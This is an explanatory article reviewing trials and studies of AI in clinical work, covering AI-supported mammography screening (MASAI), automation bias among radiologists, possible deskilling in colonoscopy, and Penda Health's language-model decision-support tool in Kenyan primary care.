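The Greek teachers could see the original mark while they were checking it. Many breast screening programmes avoid that problem by having two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If the two readings don't settle the matter, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator decides. Double reading finds more cancers and calls fewer women back for further tests, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*.

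Double reading also uses a lot of expert time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, in programmes that are short of radiologists. One way to save time is to drop the second reading for examinations where it is least likely to matter, but these have to be identified in advance.

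### Sending the second reading where the risk is highest

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), AI software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

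*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations were each read by only one radiologist. For 10,000 women, that means 9,000 examinations read once and 1,000 read twice, or 11,000 readings. Standard practice is to read every examination twice, which takes 20,000 readings, so the saving is 45%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the trial measured a saving of 44.2%.

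If h is the share of examinations that two people read, the saving in readings is (1 − h)/2. If a radiologist has to read every examination, the saving can't exceed half. That rule is stricter than the wholesaler's, which let four-fifths of the invoices pass with nobody looking at them. The saving in hours may be smaller than the saving in readings, because the examinations that still get two readings are the most suspicious ones and probably take longer.

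Another option is to let the AI replace one of the two radiologists and send disagreements to arbitration. The *Multi-vendor evaluation* simulated this on 275,900 past examinations, and the share that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The saving in expert time depends heavily on how long each arbitration takes. If it takes as long as one reading, 10,000 women need the equivalent of 11,230 human readings instead of 20,330, a saving of 45%. If it takes as long as four readings, the saving is only 30%. The simulation's own estimates cover the same range, from 30.0% to 44.8%.

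Single reading also removes a source of feedback. When two radiologists read the same images independently, a disagreement immediately reveals a possible mistake. Without a second reading, a missed cancer may be found only when it causes symptoms or appears at a later screening. A programme could recover some of this feedback by sending a random 2% of the low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist. That would add 180 readings for every 10,000 women and reduce the saving from 45% to 44%.

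### What MASAI found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They assigned the women between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19 of them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

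| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, which here means the share of cancers that screening found rather than missed. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme cleared.

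MASAI had a non-inferiority design, so it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a preset margin of 20%. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. This is good evidence that removing most of the second readings did not raise the interval-cancer rate by 20% or more.

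The trial is not good evidence that AI lowered the rate of interval cancers, because the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. If the underlying rates were the same, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(82 + 93), or 13. Lund University announced the results with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not be true of the next 100,000. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

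Choosing the margin is a value judgement. At the standard group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 350 extra cases in every million women screened. Someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable in return for reducing the radiologists' readings by almost half.

The increase in cancers found at screening is much better supported, with a ratio of 1.29 and a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.51. This increase also explains most of the improvement in sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers. Sensitivity with AI was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It would still have reached 78% if the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76.

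AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening anyway, and finding them earlier may help. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because earlier detection would leave fewer cancers for the next round to find. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that those rounds and cost-effectiveness still need study.

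### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

MASAI measured the overall result of reading with AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked separately at the cases where it was wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

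| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

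These figures do not show how often a real system would mislead radiologists. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms even without the AI, so automation bias can't explain the whole drop.

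In screening, the software can also fail to mark a cancer, and radiologists who have become complacent may then miss it too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small, and its examinations included an unusually high number of AI errors. But it compared the same readers with and without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues did not do.

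This kind of error could be particularly harmful in a programme that routes examinations as MASAI did. If the AI misses a cancer and gives the examination a low score, only one radiologist reads it, with no AI mark on the cancer.

### Help and harm in the same readers

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial AI system in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The system marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on brain scans. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had falsely marked at least one aneurysm.

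These false alarms affected three radiology residents most. When they read without the AI, they rated the places it had wrongly marked "certainly" free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI, they did so in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Among three board-certified radiologists, the number of "certainly" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The ratings of three experienced neuroradiologists did not change.

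The residents, whom the AI misled most, also benefited most from it. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Reading times across the nine radiologists fell by about a quarter, from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital that judged the system only by the aneurysms its residents found would overlook the unnecessary scans it led to.

Two radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a finding marked by the AI even if they doubted it. This differs from automation bias because the radiologist still doubts the finding. It also makes the feedback misleading, because the hospital's records would show that the radiologist accepted a finding they disagreed with.

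The study had few readers and few scans. In all but one case, the reference standard was the agreement of two neuroradiologists, which no more definitive test confirmed. Kim and colleagues also chose the scans based on what the AI had marked, so the results are weak evidence about aneurysms that the AI misses, even though many of the readers said they trusted it not to miss them.

### How both sets of findings can be true

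Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, while MASAI combined the two at whatever rate they occurred. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, a radiologist's overall accuracy is

(1 − e) × accuracy when the suggestion is right + e × accuracy when it is wrong

By this calculation, the inexperienced group's overall accuracy is 62% when 30% of suggestions are wrong, 74% when 10% are wrong and 79% when 2% are wrong. Accuracy rises only because there are fewer wrong suggestions, since the calculation assumes that radiologists respond to them in the same way however rare they are. If a more reliable system makes radiologists check less, their accuracy when a suggestion is wrong could fall further.

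Whether AI helps overall also depends on how much it improves the other readings. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, radiologists miss an extra 3.2 of every 100 cancers. To make up for this, their sensitivity on the cancers that the AI marks must rise by 3.6 percentage points. If the AI misses 30% of cancers and the fall is the same, it must rise by 13.7 points.

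In MASAI, the gains evidently outweighed the losses among cancers found at screening. The interval-cancer result also limits how much harm complacency could have done, since many of the cancers that a complacent reader overlooked would have appeared as interval cancers. Still, some women may have had cancers that two unaided radiologists would have found but one radiologist with AI missed. Nobody can identify these women, because the trial did not have each mammogram read both ways.

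The kind of AI output may also matter. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check because the radiologist only has to look there, whereas checking a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. The BI-RADS categories in the experiment were closer to a diagnosis than to a mark. The explanation is plausible, but Sánchez presents it as an untested hypothesis, and the false alarms in the aneurysm study were marks that the residents could have checked.

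### Asking doctors to judge first

If the AI's answer influences doctors, one remedy is to ask for their own answer before they see it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Clinicians in Kenya use a related arrangement, in which the AI comments only after they have decided. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing in a randomised trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November.

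The trial had 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, although the paper calls them all physicians. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then edited its recommendations to be 90% accurate in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

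Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, so concluding that judging first did not help is safer than concluding that it did harm.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong. Each recording had only two possible answers, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with the AI gave up a correct one. The participants' first answers were no less accurate in the later blocks than in the earlier ones, so they could still do the task. But their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become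 less reliable, and when the researchers asked about changes, only 37.5% said they had noticed.

This was a laboratory task without patients, and the AI deteriorated much faster than most real systems would. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, which makes it harder to tell which problem caused the results in that block. The trial is still a serious warning to anyone who plans to rely on judging first, because participants recorded the correct answer and then changed it.

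The first answers could be more useful to the hospital than to the doctor who gives them. Suppose doctors working unaided are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If there are only two possible answers, the doctor and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected rate of agreement is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Expected agreement with doctors' first answers |
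|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 20% |

A single doctor would struggle to notice the first drop in this table from ten cases. A hospital that combined the first answers of 24 doctors would have 240 cases per block, enough to see the drop clearly. The hospital would have to record the first answers separately, because the final ones have already moved towards the AI. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction.

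However, hospitals don't always check how well their AI tools work. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

Breast screening offers a stronger version of judging first. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that if the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Unlike the participants in the heart-sound trial, a radiologist could not quietly drop her own answer when the AI disagreed, because colleagues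 discussed the case with her first reading on record. However, two radiologists still read every examination, and the AI adds meetings.

### Planting test cases

None of these arrangements measures what share of AI errors a hospital's own radiologists catch. The hospital can measure this by planting cases with known answers in their ordinary work. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a blog post for company executives, Neely (2026) proposes that any organisation relying on human oversight do this and also set thresholds at which the AI must hand the decision over.

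A screening programme could test radiologists with cases from its archive, including mammograms in which the AI marked healthy tissue and others in which it missed a cancer that a biopsy later confirmed. The cases should look like ordinary work, and the software should reveal them as tests once the radiologist has answered, so that no patient receives the result. The programme should not add false AI suggestions to the mammograms of women who are waiting for a result.

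Each radiologist would need many test cases for a precise estimate. If a radiologist catches 40 of 50 errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With one test case in every 200 readings, collecting those 50 results would take 10,000 readings, or 40 weeks at 250 readings a week. The test cases would add only 0.5% to reading time, compared with the 44% that routing saves. A programme could get an answer sooner by combining the results of all its radiologists, but the average might hide one person who has stopped checking.

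Planting cases more often would give faster results but would change what the programme measures. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If radiologists see errors every day, they may become more alert than they would be in ordinary work, or they may stop trusting the AI, as Bainbridge feared operators would if a computer failed too often.

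A test with planted errors measures the problem but does not solve it, and more training, the usual response to a poor score, may not be enough. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course did not prevent this effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

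### Do doctors lose the skill?

All of these safeguards depend on doctors still being able to do the work without AI. The best-known evidence that AI might erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

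Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

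This was an observational study. Patients came on AI days by chance, but every centre introduced AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients. Data from similar centres that did not introduce AI would have shown whether detection fell there too.

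Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). There were too few of these adenomas to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, which would harm patients just as much on days without AI but might be easier to reverse. In one of the published replies, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when AI was on.

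Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another reply, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who leave part of the searching to AI may focus more on other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish data don't show whether the doctors improved at anything else. In their answer to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

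They also raise a wider problem for trials of AI. If the same doctors work with and without AI, and exposure to it makes their unaided work worse, the trial will overstate the benefit of AI. In colonoscopy, a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure and the 6.0-point decline were both right, a clinic would have to use AI in at least 43% of its colonoscopies to find more adenomas overall. If deskilling had inflated the 8.1 points, the share would have to be higher.

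Other studies have not found the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses research by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not get worse, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill. Deskilling is a reasonable concern in colonoscopy but not an established effect. It is even less certain in mammography, where radiologists study still images and can look again.

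Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it. This would add little work in breast screening. If a programme like MASAI had two radiologists read a random 5% of examinations without AI, 10,000 women would need 11,450 readings instead of 11,000, and the reduction in readings would fall from 45% to 43%. The radiologists would keep up their skill at reading without AI, and the programme would have a continuing record of how well they do it.

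## Clinicians in Kenya whose decisions an AI checks

At Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician decides first. A large language model tool called AI Consult then checks the decision against the rest of the patient's record and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Radiologists who use AI, by contrast, often see its marks before they have decided.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe on their own, for patients of every age. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow signal for his fast heart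 rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a whooshing sound. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Two large studies have tried to measure how often the tool makes a difference.

### The version that clinicians had to ask

The first version of Penda's tool, launched in February 2024, responded only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, and the researchers warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to activate themselves.

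Clinicians rated 31% of the responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive. The ratings gave little sign of the problems that a panel of physicians found. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the panel reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug or a missing diagnosis. Clinicians appeared to adopt at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115, although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. The panel reviewed only the longest type of response, so its figures and the clinicians' ratings don't cover exactly the same advice.

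*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team had checked 100 responses earlier that year and found none harmful, though one record had too little information to assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in the other 99 would be about 3 in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different ideas of what counts as harmful.

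### One visit, step by step

The current version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. It checks the record at five points: the complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment. Each check starts when the clinician fills in one of these fields and moves to another. The software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name, and instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

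| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues |

Korom and colleagues publish the record of a child aged two and a half who had vomited four times. The clinician examined the child, ordered a blood count and a throat test for streptococcus, and diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count showed anaemia, which the clinician left out of the diagnosis. A red pop-up flagged the omission and suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency.

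After a red signal, the clinician can leave her decision as it is or change it. If she leaves it, the visit continues and Penda records the visit as "left in red". If she changes it, the model checks the record again and usually returns yellow or green once she has dealt with the problem. In the case above, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. In another, a clinician removed metronidazole, an antibiotic she had prescribed for a toddler's ordinary diarrhoea.

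The child's final record still listed acute bacterial tonsillitis despite a negative streptococcus test, and the published alert did not mention this discrepancy. A record can still contain errors after a clinician corrects the problem raised in an alert.

### How clinicians' feedback changed the alerts

A tool that interrupts people too often causes alert fatigue, in which they start to dismiss warnings without reading them, but one that rarely interrupts will miss more errors. Penda set this balance without retraining the model, by rewriting its instructions and adding examples of what should count as red, yellow or green.

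Some of the changes made the alerts stricter and others made them more lenient. Penda added examples so that missing vital signs would produce a red signal. Early versions also produced red signals for gaps in the patient's history, but Penda relaxed that standard because the clinics could not have met it without drastically changing how they took notes. Clinicians also reported alerts that made no sense locally. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a warning about a child's missing blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure in children.

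The timing of the checks also mattered. In an early design, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda made the checks run when the clinician leaves each field. Testers also noticed that clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick to show that there was none. In live use, responses slowed when many clinicians worked at once. Penda discovered this by watching clinicians at every clinic, and engineers then cut the average delay to under three seconds.

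Clinicians could still click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they rated 12.5% of about 155,000 responses during the 2025 study. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks. The share then stayed between 4% and 7%, which suggests that the changes removed some of the most irritating alerts.

### Getting clinicians to act on warnings

At first, clinicians with the tool left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as clinicians without it. (The software also ran for the second group, but it logged its signals without showing them.) Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring useful advice.

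From March 2025, Penda therefore worked harder to get clinicians to use the tool. It had trained them at the start, and now it also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic as a champion to explain the tool and coach the others every week. Teaching sessions covered real cases in which a red signal had improved a patient's care. Managers asked clinicians to write notes during the visit rather than afterwards, since a warning about a prescription is of little use once the patient has collected the drugs. Penda also sent each clinician her left-in-red rate and showed how it ranked against her colleagues'.

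The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. However, rates rose again towards the end among the clinicians who had the highest ones, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped engaging with the tool. The rate also has a weakness as a target, because a clinician can lower it by writing more or by following a bad suggestion, as well as by giving better care.

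### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared visits from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda had randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to use AI Consult; 57 had it and 49 did not. The study gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page lists 20,859 visits for the first group, which matches the stated total, so someone probably swapped two digits in the study, an error that does not affect the results.

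To judge the care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know about AI Consult or the study's purpose. For each visit, they scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The main analysis covers the period from March, when the coaching was under way. The error rates below are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

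| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18%) |

In February, before the coaching began, diagnostic errors fell by only 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and neither change was statistically significant. Coaching may explain the later improvement, but Penda was also fixing the software in February, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

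The physicians often disagreed with each other, despite training, shared examples and regular sessions for questions. Two of them reviewed each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error had a Fleiss' kappa (closely related to Cohen's kappa) between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error. For treatment errors, the two physicians gave the same answer in about 61% of visits, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

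A panel with such low agreement can still detect a difference between two groups. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements would tend to obscure a real difference rather than create a false one. But the absolute error rates are much less reliable. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, calls the error rates without AI unusually high and says the reductions may be inflated. Penda's estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year depends on those high rates. There is good evidence that AI Consult reduced the errors physicians could see in the notes, but only weak evidence of how many errors it prevented.

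The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Taken at face value, the extra 3.4 minutes per visit come to about 48 minutes for each treatment error avoided.

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the research, advised on developing the tool and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Its employees were co-authors and took part in the analysis and reporting. The random assignment and blind ratings limit how far OpenAI's involvement could have distorted the results, but that involvement was a good reason for others to run a separate trial.

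### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports that trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in designing, running or reporting the trial.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The design was cluster-randomised, since all of an officer's patients were in the same group. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan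 family physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group. The two physicians discussed disagreements and called in a third if necessary, which is a firmer standard than one lawyer reading documents alone.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

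The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly lower in the group without the tool, but the adjusted estimate favours the tool. This can happen because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. Adjusting for such differences is sensible, but Michigan Public's report of "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" gives only the adjusted estimate. The safest reading is that a very large benefit is unlikely, but a modest benefit, no effect and a small harm are all possible.

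The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes by officers with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and completeness (1.68), and all three differences were highly statistically significant. The groups did not differ detectably in correct antibiotic use, incorrect use of malaria drugs, or the treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and the median visit took 11 minutes in each, so the longer visits seen in the 2025 study may be avoidable.

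Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient. In a later, unplanned analysis, antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. That saving would more than cover the running cost, but not necessarily the cost of building and supporting the tool.

Nobody attributed a serious adverse event to the tool. Among the patients in the analysis, 14 with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went into hospital. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of them. The more common problem here seems to have been that clinicians used too little of the AI's good advice, whereas the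 radiologists misled by false suggestions had trusted AI too much.

### Why better ratings may not mean fewer sick patients

Some of the difference between the ratings and the outcomes arises because the physicians rated notes and never met the patients. If a clinician asks about travel but doesn't write down the answer, the physician may mark the history as deficient. A tool that gets the clinician to write it down raises the rating without changing the consultation. In the trial, officers could also copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes. Better notes can help the next clinician who sees the patient, but that benefit may not appear within 14 days.

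Better decisions can also have little effect on short-term recovery. Most of Penda's patients have infections, coughs and similar complaints, many of which clear up without the right treatment and sometimes even with the wrong one. The toddler with diarrhoea would probably have recovered with or without metronidazole. Taking it off the prescription spared the child possible side effects and helped slightly to limit antibiotic resistance. The trial's main outcome was unlikely to capture either benefit. The other child's iron deficiency could affect their health for years without causing a return visit within two weeks.

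Even if better decisions do prevent some failures, a trial needs many patients to detect the change. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The trial's planners multiplied their sample by 1.5, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. With a failure rate of 2% without the tool, the totals for both groups are:

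| Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 32,000 |
| 1.75% | 138,000 |

The planners chose the first row and set a target of 9,000 patients, including an allowance for those they might lose. The trial could therefore detect a halving of treatment failures but would probably miss a reduction of a quarter. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

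The true effect could be small because few treatment errors may lead to treatment failure. Ratings in the 2025 study suggest that AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about 7 out of 100 visits. If one in 50 of those errors (an invented figure) would have led to a treatment failure within 14 days, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.86%. A trial would need more than 400,000 patients to detect that difference, so a trial of 9,000 could show no measurable effect even if the tool prevented thousands of errors a year at Penda.

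The way Penda ran the trial may have shrunk the difference further. Officers received no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike the clinicians in the 2025 study. Enrolment also began four days after that study ended. If the trial assigned many of the same officers afresh, roughly half of those in its control group had just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult and could have kept any good habits they learned.

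These results don't show that patients benefited. The same results would appear if the tool mostly improved the notes, and telling the difference would require a larger trial or longer follow-up. Asking patients would not settle the question either. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better after eight days, a difference that chance could explain. Patients were also less likely to seek care elsewhere if a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones). Some patients may be happiest when the clinician gives them something they don't need.

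### Did clinicians learn, or write for the tool?

During the 2025 study, the share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals. It stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Since the same software checked both groups, changes to its instructions can't explain the gap.

Korom and colleagues think the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. If so, the tool and the clinicians gave each other feedback, and the tool improved the clinicians' skills, the opposite of the deskilling that some researchers fear in colonoscopy. The share of first treatment checks that came back red also fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, so the clinicians were doing more than recording fuller histories. The blinded physicians also noticed fewer inappropriate medicines, which longer notes alone would not easily explain.

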